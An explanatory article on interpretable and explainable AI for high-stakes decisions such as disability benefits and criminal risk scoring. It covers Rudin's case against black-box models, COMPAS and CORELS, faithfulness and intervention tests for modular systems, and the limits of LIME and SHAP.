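# Interpretable AI for high-stakes decisions: what splitting a system into inspectable modules can and cannot show

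## What do "interpretable", "explainable" and "modular" mean?

Interpretable AI is research on AI systems whose workings a person can follow. It matters most where software helps make decisions about individuals. Courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, lenders use it to score borrowers, hospitals to sort patients, and benefit offices to process claims. Some researchers keep the decision-making model simple enough to read. Others accept a model that nobody can read, then explain its outputs afterwards. A newer proposal is to build the system from separate parts for memory, reasoning, planning and text generation, so that people can examine each part on its own.

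Suppose a woman with a spinal condition applies for a disability benefit and sends in 180 pages of medical records. Software picks out the relevant facts, applies the agency's points table and drafts a letter. A caseworker signs the letter, and the agency refuses her claim. This case is invented, but the US Social Security Administration plans to use a tool for analysing medical language, among other systems, to improve its disability decisions, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. Agencies tend to insist that a person still decides. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports this assurance from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The Independent reports the same from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which has also trained staff to check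 its tool's results before relying on them.

The applicant needs to know which findings of fact the refusal rests on, what evidence the agency considered, what would have to be different for her to qualify, and how to get a mistake corrected. US law already requires much of this for veterans' claims. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) lists what a decision notice must contain, including a summary of the evidence, the findings in the claimant's favour, the elements she failed to satisfy, and instructions for obtaining the evidence.

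The caseworker has a few minutes to work out whether the software's summary matches the file and which pages she should check. An auditor looks across thousands of claims to see whether the system treats similar cases alike and whether its errors fall mainly on one group. The developer has to find the part that produced an error and predict what else a repair would change. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) separates local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, knowing the general patterns in a model's behaviour. The applicant wants the local kind and the auditor the global kind. The paper also proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that a person's expertise and available time change what counts as a good explanation.

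A decision is high-stakes when it has a large effect on a person and is hard to reverse. The refusal meets both conditions. The applicant can appeal, but the appeal may take so long that the refusal is in practice final. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that, as of 2017, injured veterans in the United States waited an average of five to seven years for their disability appeals, and an estimated 7% died waiting.

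High stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that aircraft collision avoidance systems work without one, because engineers have studied and validated the problem so thoroughly that people trust the output. They trace the need to incompleteness, which means that nobody can fully write down what the system should achieve. The benefit agency, for example, can't specify in advance everything that fair treatment of a person with a fluctuating illness requires. This differs from uncertainty, which the agency can measure, such as how often its software misreads a walking distance.

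### The parts of the benefit system

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again. The model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, called weights, which people can't readily interpret. In the benefit system, the language model turns the medical records into a few facts for the points table, in what is called the extraction step, and writes the letter at the end.

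Suppose the table gives 10 points to a person who can walk less than 50 metres, 4 points to one who can walk 50 to 200 metres, and 2 more to anyone who needs help to wash. A person needs at least 8 points to get the benefit. The applicant's physiotherapist wrote that she manages 200 metres on a good day and about 40 on most days. The language model extracted "200 metres". She also needs help to wash, so she received 4 + 2 = 6 points and was refused. With "40 metres", she would have received 10 + 2 = 12 points and the benefit.

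The points table is an interpretable model: a model simple or constrained enough that a person can follow how it turns an input into an output. That definition hides some disagreement. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word freely without agreeing on a meaning, and he split the idea of a transparent model into three properties:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
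- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it settles on a single solution.

Nearly ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still treats interpretability as ill-defined and sorts models by these properties. The points table is simulatable and decomposable, and algorithmic transparency hardly applies because nobody trained the table.

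A model can be too large to be simulatable. Lipton argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a very long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the length of a single calculation in it. In a decision tree with thousands of branches, the path for one claimant may have only a dozen steps. The claimant could check her own path in an afternoon, but an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats everyone with a spinal condition may have to read most of it.

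Suppose the agency had dropped the points table and had the language model read the 180 pages and output "refuse" directly. Any reasons given with the refusal would be a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that the model itself or a separate procedure produces afterwards. Recent papers often reserve "explainable" for such systems and "interpretable" for models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions depends on that difference. Older usage is looser. Doshi-Velez and Kim count a system as interpretable if it can be explained or presented to a human in understandable terms, which covers both kinds.

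A module is a part of a system with a stated job and a defined input and output. The benefit software might have a memory module that finds the relevant pages, a planning module that decides whether to request another medical report, a reasoning module that holds the points table, and language-model modules that extract the facts and write the letter. A trace is the stored record of what each module received and returned while the software handled the claim. One line of the applicant's trace would show the physiotherapist's letter as input and "200 metres" as output. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for benefit eligibility. A language model suggests values for variables such as income and residency, a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables with stated probabilities linking them) draws the conclusion, a language model puts the result into words,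 and the trace remains available for an appeal.

"Modular" describes only where the boundaries between a system's parts lie, so a module can be a language model, as two are in the benefit system. Lipton's decomposability is much stricter because it requires every parameter to have an intuitive meaning, and a modular system that contains a language model doesn't meet that requirement.

### Why published code can stay opaque

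The agency could publish the program, the weights and the points table, and the applicant might still learn nothing about her refusal. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) explains why by distinguishing three kinds of opacity. Some systems are opaque because companies or governments deliberately keep them secret. Others are opaque to most people because reading code is a specialist skill. Still others are opaque even to specialists, because machine learning at scale produces procedures that do not match the steps in which humans reason.

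Publication ends the secrecy, and an expert acting for the applicant can make up for the missing skill, but neither does much about the opacity that comes from learning at scale. The program that runs a language model consists largely of instructions to multiply and add, and it would be the same whatever text the model had learned from. Whether the model returns 200 or 40 depends on its weights, and no single weight stands for walking distance. Enormous numbers of weights contribute to each output, and also to outputs on unrelated subjects.

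Law has a milder version of this problem. The labour and employment part of Colorado's code is public and written for human readers, but it runs to nearly 400,000 words, Magesh and colleagues report. They also cite a California benefits adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. Still, a lawyer can argue about what a provision in that code means, while a published weight offers nothing comparable to argue about.

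Publishing a model's weights still lets outsiders experiment on it, which they cannot do with a secret system. They can run the model, alter the weights and observe the output, but this does not mean they can read the model.

### Seeing, understanding, verifying, contesting

People who ask for transparency may be asking for any of four things, and a system can provide one without the others.

Seeing the process means having access to what happened. The applicant has that access if the agency sends her 900 pages of trace, with the misread walking distance on page 611. Understanding the process means being able to use what she has seen. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two exercises that test understanding. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she also gets the output and works out what must change to obtain a different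 one. The applicant passes the counterfactual exercise if she can tell that "40 metres" would have brought her 12 points. She could do so from one page showing the points table and the two extracted facts, but would probably fail with the 900-page trace.

Verifying a system means checking it against a stated standard, which does not require anyone to understand how it works inside. An auditor could take 1,000 old claims that a panel of doctors has already decided, run them through the software and count the disagreements. An error rate of 2% might satisfy the auditor, but an applicant could still be among the 20 in 1,000 whose claims the software gets wrong. People can also understand a system that nobody has verified. For example, everyone in the office may understand the points table even though nobody has checked whether the statute means the distance a person can walk once or repeatedly.

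The result of a check depends on the standard the checker picks. The VA grants certain benefits to survivors of veterans through software that extracts data from scanned documents and applies predefined rules. Staff handle any claim the rules cannot grant. The department's own staff devised the rules, so they at least could understand them. Yet the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions had a legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or the letter, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence or a missing favourable finding, although the evidence supported the grant in most of these cases. The department had also been checking its automated claims, but its checklist mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, so a decision could pass even if its letter did not meet legal requirements.

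A right of appeal is not enough to make a decision contestable. For Leonelli, the affected person must be able to examine the reasoning, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. Lipton similarly requires that the explanation contain claims that somebody could show to be false, and that there be a way to change the decision if they are. She can use the physiotherapist's letter to refute "You can walk 200 metres", but there is no specific claim for her to refute in "Your overall functional capacity does not meet the threshold".

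The applicant might see the trace, understand the table and prove the misreading, but still lose because the agency has no procedure for correcting an extracted fact. Or a judge might rehear her claim from the beginning and award the benefit without opening the trace. By Leonelli's definition, the original decision would then be open to appeal but not contestable, because nobody would have disputed the software's reasoning. The next claimant with good days and bad days would meet the same error.

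### Faithfulness and the intervention test

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but to judge whether it is faithful, they must compare it with the computation. Suppose the letter gives walking distance as the ground for refusal, when the output actually depended on a two-year gap in the applicant's treatment records. The explanation is unfaithful even if the statement about walking is true. She would get a new walking test, resolve that issue, and be refused again. Lipton describes how such explanations can arise without anybody intending to deceive. In a system built by Krening and colleagues, one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given, so its explanations may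 sound right but misdescribe the decisions. Lipton adds that humans also give unfaithful explanations, citing admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership", which often disguised discrimination.

In an intervention test, the tester changes or disables one part of a system and checks whether the output changes as it should if that part does its stated job. In the benefit case, the tester would replace "200 metres" with "40 metres" in the input to the reasoning module and change nothing else. The score should go from 6 to 12 and the draft from refusal to award. If the draft is still a refusal, the points table does not determine the decision. The tester has to choose a case where the distance affects the outcome. A claimant with 20 points from other activities would get the benefit at either distance, so an unchanged award would not show whether the table determines the decision.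 A result that matches a specific prediction written down beforehand is also stronger evidence than a change alone. Switching a module off, for example, may alter the letter only because the language model received less text.

The test matters especially for modular systems because developers can give a module any name, whatever it computes. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a module's name and its computation as separate claims, and begins with four questions about the code. What does the module compute? Is that a real algorithm, a table of rules, a renamed rule of thumb, an empty placeholder or a name with nothing behind it? Does the computed value reach any output? What side effects does it have? The paper then uses interventions to check predictions fixed in advance. A value written to a log counts as reaching an output only if it can change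 the system's behaviour. A module named "medical reasoning" could therefore fill the applicant's trace with sensible remarks about her spine without affecting the refusal, and someone who read only the trace could not tell.

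## Should only interpretable models make high-stakes decisions?

If a points table decides the claim, the table is itself the explanation, so nobody has to check whether a separate explanation is faithful. Cynthia Rudin, of Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should decide this way wherever they can. The paper criticises the habit of building an opaque model first and explaining it afterwards. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner.

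### Rudin's argument

A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that if the imitation were perfect, the agency could replace the opaque model with the explanation. But an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a claimant can't tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A black defendant would then read that the model predicted his rearrest because of his race, although race is not one of its inputs.

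This argument has less force against an explanation that covers a single decision. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The lender can rerun the model with the lower figure and see whether that is true, and the statement doesn't have to imitate the model for anybody else. Rudin replies that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and that such a statement doesn't tell a decision-maker how to weigh facts outside the database. (LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each input contributed, have failures of their own.)

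Rudin also argues that complexity hides mistakes. COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information, many of which staff type in. If 1% of the entries are wrong, she calculates, more than half of all questionnaires contain an error. If errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. At the same rate, about 9% of nine-item forms would contain an error. A judge may also know something that the score leaves out, such as that the crime was much worse than the charge suggests. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable score, they could see what was missing and allow for it.

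People accept these drawbacks because they expect better predictions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a report on two citizens' juries, starts from the premise that more explainable systems may be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off must exist. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and debt. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting those improved performance significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well as black boxes, and one from Rudin's group won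 a prize.

She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on the organisation that wants to use or sell the black box. Her weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Even that might change something because, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

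The strong rule is hard to enforce because nobody can try every interpretable model. A company could search half-heartedly and announce that no suitable one exists. A company that charges for each prediction would have a motive to do this, because it would lose that income if a free interpretable model did the same job. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. She accepts that applying such a rule too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

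### COMPAS and Glenn Rodríguez

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, sells it for decisions on bail, sentencing, parole and prison housing. Staff answer 137 questions about a person's criminal record, family, work and attitudes. Each risk scale uses some of the answers and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 usually counts as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. Severson (2026) reports in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* that hundreds of US jurisdictions use it. Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but keeps the weights secret.

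The documented COMPAS formula for violent reoffending weights five inputs. The score falls with age and age at first arrest, and rises with a history of violence, a history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. Rudin concedes that COMPAS would count as interpretable if the company published it in full. Because it is opaque through secrecy, it is a better example of the harm done by secrecy than by complexity.

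The secrecy misled outside analysts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that being black raised a defendant's COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, even after accounting for criminal history and sex. Its analysis assumed that each extra year of age changed the score by the same amount, as the documented formula implies. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked this assumption by plotting scores against age and examining the lowest score at each age. People with those scores often had no criminal history, so the lower edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. That edge would be straight if the documented formula were right, but it bends. The general score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, and by only 0.021 a year after 50.

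Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger, so an analysis that gets age wrong can attribute part of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, which is a weaker claim than that it does not. They can't confirm their reconstruction, because only Northpointe has the formula. The company replied that its guide for practitioners had described the score informally. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) responded "It is an equation!" in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

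Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, faced the same secrecy. He had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board turned him down in 2016, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that the board named his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct as a significant concern. The staff member who filled in his questionnaire had wrongly ticked "yes" on one question.

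Rodríguez knew the tick was wrong, but he couldn't tell from his form whether it had made any difference. Other prisoners showed him their results. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19, which asks for the assessor's opinion, and Rodríguez concluded that this one answer was "changing everything". He also found men with recent violence on their records who had a "no" on that question and a low misconduct score. None of this got his score corrected, but in 2017 he went back to the board, argued for release despite the faulty score, and won.

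A published formula would have let Rodríguez recalculate his score with "no" and show the board the result, though it would not have prevented the wrong tick. The board could also have asked the company to rerun the secret formula with the right answer, so he also lacked a procedure for correcting mistakes. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS can see its full scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues point out that this access does not extend to the person being scored, a complaint that also arose in the Wisconsin case State v. Loomis.

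### Three rules against 137 questions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a readable model could match COMPAS. Their method, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether a Broward County defendant would reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
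3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS gives every possible rule list a total, which it tries to make as small as possible:

total = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least half a percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS builds them from the top rule down. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest total that any completed version could reach, given that the mistakes made by the existing rules will remain and each of those rules adds 0.005. If that minimum is no lower than the total for the best complete list so far, CORELS drops the unfinished list and every list that would begin with it. Once no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is provably optimal.

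The proof covers only rule lists built from the conditions CORELS started with, and only the training data. Within those limits, it helps with the weak point in Rudin's rule, because a company could prove that no such list reaches a given training accuracy instead of just reporting that it failed to find one.

To test the lists on new people, Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts and, for each part, trained a list on the other nine and tested it on that one. The ten lists were nearly identical to the one above, and most had an age band of 21 to 22 in the second rule. Their average accuracy was 66.5%, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviation between test groups was almost two percentage points, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. Random forests, support vector machines and other standard methods did not differ significantly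 in accuracy either.

The comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues followed ProPublica in counting medium and high scores as "yes" and low scores as "no", which discards much of the information in a ten-point scale. CORELS was also trained on defendants from the same county as those in the test. Still, a commercial tool with 137 questions should predict better than a model that uses only age, sex and prior offences, and on this test it didn't. Both methods misclassified about a third of the defendants, so their predictions are a poor basis for keeping anyone in prison.

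Readers can criticise the list without help from its makers. It predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will reoffend, including one with no previous offences. It also ignores everything a prisoner does to change, so a record of rehabilitation like Rodríguez's would not alter the "yes" given to anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin and colleagues say they do not recommend using the list. They want judges to start from a readable score and adjust it for facts such as taking part in a re-entry programme. ProPublica reports that a recent Louisiana law handed much of the parole board's power to a score called TIGER, which uses factors that prisoners cannot change and ignores their efforts at rehabilitation. Publishing TIGER's formula would not change which factors it uses.

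The list also leaves the argument about race unsettled. In one run, CORELS had race available as an input but never used it. Still, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Because the list has only three inputs, the likely reason is easy to find. Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A court can then debate whether prior offences should count so heavily.

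Northpointe's representatives objected that the search behind CORELS is itself complex. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the data produced the model, and inference opacity means that they cannot explain why the model gives a particular output for a given input. A defendant who wants to dispute a prediction mainly needs a model without inference opacity, and the four-line model that CORELS produced meets that need, however complex the search was.

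### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin explains ties like the one in Broward County with the idea of a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman had observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Take a family of models F. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

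R(ε) = all f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small margin. If the best model gets 33% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, every model that gets 34% or fewer wrong belongs to the set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that ε can also be a percentage of the best model's loss.

If simple models are scattered among all the possible models, a large set of good models will probably contain a simple one, while a tiny set may contain none. But if the simple models are all similar to one another, even a large set can miss them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) therefore sets out assumptions under which one can prove that a simpler model exists before anybody looks for it. Without such assumptions, a large set of good models suggests that a simple one exists but doesn't prove it.

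Nobody can map the Rashomon set for a real problem, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* offers a rule of thumb. If several different kinds of algorithm, such as boosted decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression, perform about equally well, the set is probably large. They do perform about equally well on the Broward data. Reoffending also depends on a great deal that court records leave out, so we can't tell from the data which of many models is right. A task where the inputs nearly determine the answer might have a much smaller set.

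Models in the same Rashomon set can make different predictions about the same person. Two lists could each be right about 66% of defendants but differ on one woman. Rudin sees having several models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one they find easiest to read. But if the list they choose keeps the woman in jail, she might reasonably ask why they didn't use the other one.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

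Recent comparisons on tabular data find little or no gap between interpretable and opaque models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared several opaque models with an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate readable contribution from each input or pair of inputs. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440, well within the 0.005 difference the study had decided in advance to ignore. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL, a large neural network pretrained for tables, took about 19 minutes. As the paper's title suggests, one reason other studies may report higher accuracy is leakage, where an input gives away the answer.

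Two other papers present more readable neural networks. KernelICL, from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), turns each prediction into a weighted average of known outcomes, so users can see which past cases counted and how much. It reached 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of TabICL. But a neural network still computes how similar two cases are, so users can't see why a past case counted heavily. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, on two datasets and fell slightly below it on three. It beat the other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, which suggests that those models had been giving up some accuracy. Both papers come from the methods' developers, who have an interest in reporting small accuracy gaps.

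In other comparisons, the opaque model performs better. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), a readable hospital score had an AUC of 0.91 and XGBoost had 0.94. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so XGBoost would order about three more pairs in every hundred correctly. The study kept the readable score in line with the hospital's current practice, so a less constrained score might have done better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached 0.917 and an additive model reached 0.900, which the paper describes as a real loss of accuracy. It also finds that an accurate black box with explanations attached loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown, which directly contradicts Rudin.

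Rudin's rule applies where performance is "the same", so whether it applies depends on how small a difference counts as the same. With a margin of 0.005, the heart-disease model performs well enough to exclude its rivals, but the fall-risk score doesn't. Somebody has to choose the margin, and a hospital that uses the score only to hand out non-slip socks might accept a wider one than a hospital that uses it to decide who gets a nurse at the bedside.

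Interpretable models can also cost more to build. Rudin says they often need more computing and expert time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models designed to use few terms took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra expense is worthwhile for decisions about someone's liberty or health.

### Images and free text

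A single pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a column headed "age", so a short list of rules about pixels would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her example of a solution is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might find that the bird's head and throat each resemble those of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities and names the species with the highest total. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

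The comparisons are part of the computation, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. But the network has learned its own measure of similarity, so a person can see which throat it matched without knowing whether the match relied on colour, shape or the blur of the background. A defendant can learn much more about a decision from the CORELS list.

Free text poses a similar problem. The 180 pages in the benefit claim have no column for walking distance until a person or a program creates one. The New York grid project's data included free-text repair tickets, and its most accurate models used meaningful features that the team had built over several rounds of work. A benefit agency could do the same by having people read the files and then using a points table to decide. If a language model reads the files instead, the table is still readable, but its inputs come from an opaque model. Some writers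 conclude that language models have made Rudin's choice unavailable for this kind of work. Her evidence comes from tables of ages and prior offences, so it can't show that they are wrong.

### The case for validation instead

Much of the opposition to Rudin's position comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it works. *“Just” accuracy?*, which takes a different view from London's, quotes his remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". London thinks accuracy supported by empirical evidence matters most. If a hospital accepts a drug because trials show it helps, it seems odd to reject a better-tested prediction because nobody can read the model.

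Marzyeh Ghassemi and co-authors took a related position in 2021, preferring rigorous validation to explanations of individual predictions. *To explain or not to explain?* describes the general view that a validated clinical system's performance matters more than its explainability. It also warns that a clinician who sees which inputs a model used may mistake a correlation for a cause. Ghassemi mainly criticizes post-hoc explanation. Rudin distrusts it too, but the two differ on what should replace it.

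Rudin could reply that a hospital can validate a readable model just as thoroughly as an opaque one. London's argument gives no reason to prefer opacity when both predict equally well. Rudin's rule does not forbid the opaque model when it predicts better, so on a strict reading the hospital could use XGBoost for fall risk. In practice, then, they disagree about how often opaque models predict better. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. The fall-risk result suggests that some hospitals would at least have to weigh a real loss of accuracy before choosing a readable model.

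She could also reply that lithium is a poor comparison for parole. A patient usually takes a drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, while Rodríguez could not refuse the consequences of his score. *“Just” accuracy?* makes a related argument about medicine, that procedural fairness requires explanations when hospitals allocate scarce resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says disputes over stopping treatment often arise because families don't know whether doctors think the treatment is hopeless or are rationing it. An opaque prediction could make these disputes worse, although the paper accepts that greater accuracy might compensate. Better data would not settle this part of the disagreement, because people can agree on every error rate and still disagree about what a refused patient deserves to know.

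Validation, like the benefit auditor's error rate, also describes only a group. Severson could study how well COMPAS predicted misconduct across 40,170 jail bookings without knowing its weights, but a prisoner can't learn from the study whether one wrong answer changed his score. Severson also notes that risk tools often predict less well in new settings than in their first validation, so an agency that relies on testing has to continue it.

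Rudin expects interpretable models to reveal faults that tests miss. Her example is a neural network that Zech and colleagues had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. She writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. But Zech and colleagues did notice it in an opaque network, while studying how well its performance carried over to other settings.

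## What can go wrong when an opaque model is explained afterwards?

A lender persuaded by London's argument might use a well-tested opaque model, but refused applicants will still ask for reasons. To answer them, the lender usually runs LIME or SHAP, the two standard methods for estimating each input's influence. Both alter the applicant's details, rerun the model and record how the output changes, so they work on almost any model and nobody has to publish its weights. (A language model's own account of its reasons is a different kind of explanation, because the model generates it as it generates any other text.)

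### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME fits a simple model near one case. It makes many copies of the applicant's record with random changes, runs the opaque model on each copy, and searches for a simple model that gives nearly the same outputs. Let f be the opaque model, g the simple one and x′ an altered copy. LIME chooses the g with the smallest total:

total = Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble the applicant, so g has to match f most closely near her. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of inputs g uses. Normally g is linear, and its coefficients are the explanation. A negative coefficient for debt means that, among records like hers, more debt tends to lower the score.

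SHAP divides the output among the inputs by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It needs a baseline for comparison, which can be one reference applicant or a whole dataset. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. If there are p inputs, input i receives

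φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This amounts to switching the inputs from baseline to applicant one at a time, noting how much the output changes when i switches, and averaging over every possible order. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline average.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input, from 128 for seven inputs to more than a million for twenty. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Much of the software therefore estimates the values from a sample.

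### Identical explanations for different models

Suppose two lending models look only at whether an applicant has an income and a job. Model A gives a score of 1 only to someone with both. Model B adds 0.5 for each.

| | Neither | Income only | Job only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose an applicant has both the income and the job, and the baseline has neither. In Model A, whichever input is switched first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. In Model B, each input adds 0.5 in either order. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both models.

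If the applicant loses her income, her score falls to 0 in Model A and to 0.5 in Model B. A lender who approves scores of 0.5 or more would then refuse her under A but still approve her under B. The Shapley values are correct, but they divide the gap between her score and the baseline among the inputs, while she wants to know how her score would change if one input changed. These quantities match in Model B only because B is linear.

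In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem extends to all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the output minus the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case.

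The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, as income can, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range of interest. The example above only illustrates the theorem, because its yes/no inputs can't vary continuously. The theorem also assumes that the family of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

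Now suppose an auditor sees only the SHAP value for income and must decide whether more income would raise or lower the score. Under these assumptions, any rule she uses satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both figures describe the worst case over all the models she might face. If her rule catches at least 80% of the cases where income lowers the score, there are models where income raises the score and the rule gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the SHAP value and guessing. The proof starts with any model behaviour near the applicant and any target SHAP value, then changes the model far from the applicant until the SHAP value matches the target. This changes the baseline average but not the model's behaviour near the applicant.

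SHAP describes linear models correctly, so the theorem does not show that every SHAP value misleads. The theorem also does not cover LIME or the gradient, which reliably describes how a model responds to sufficiently small changes in its inputs. Real training might also produce models that are easier to explain than the worst case. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether explanations could identify which direction of change raised the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

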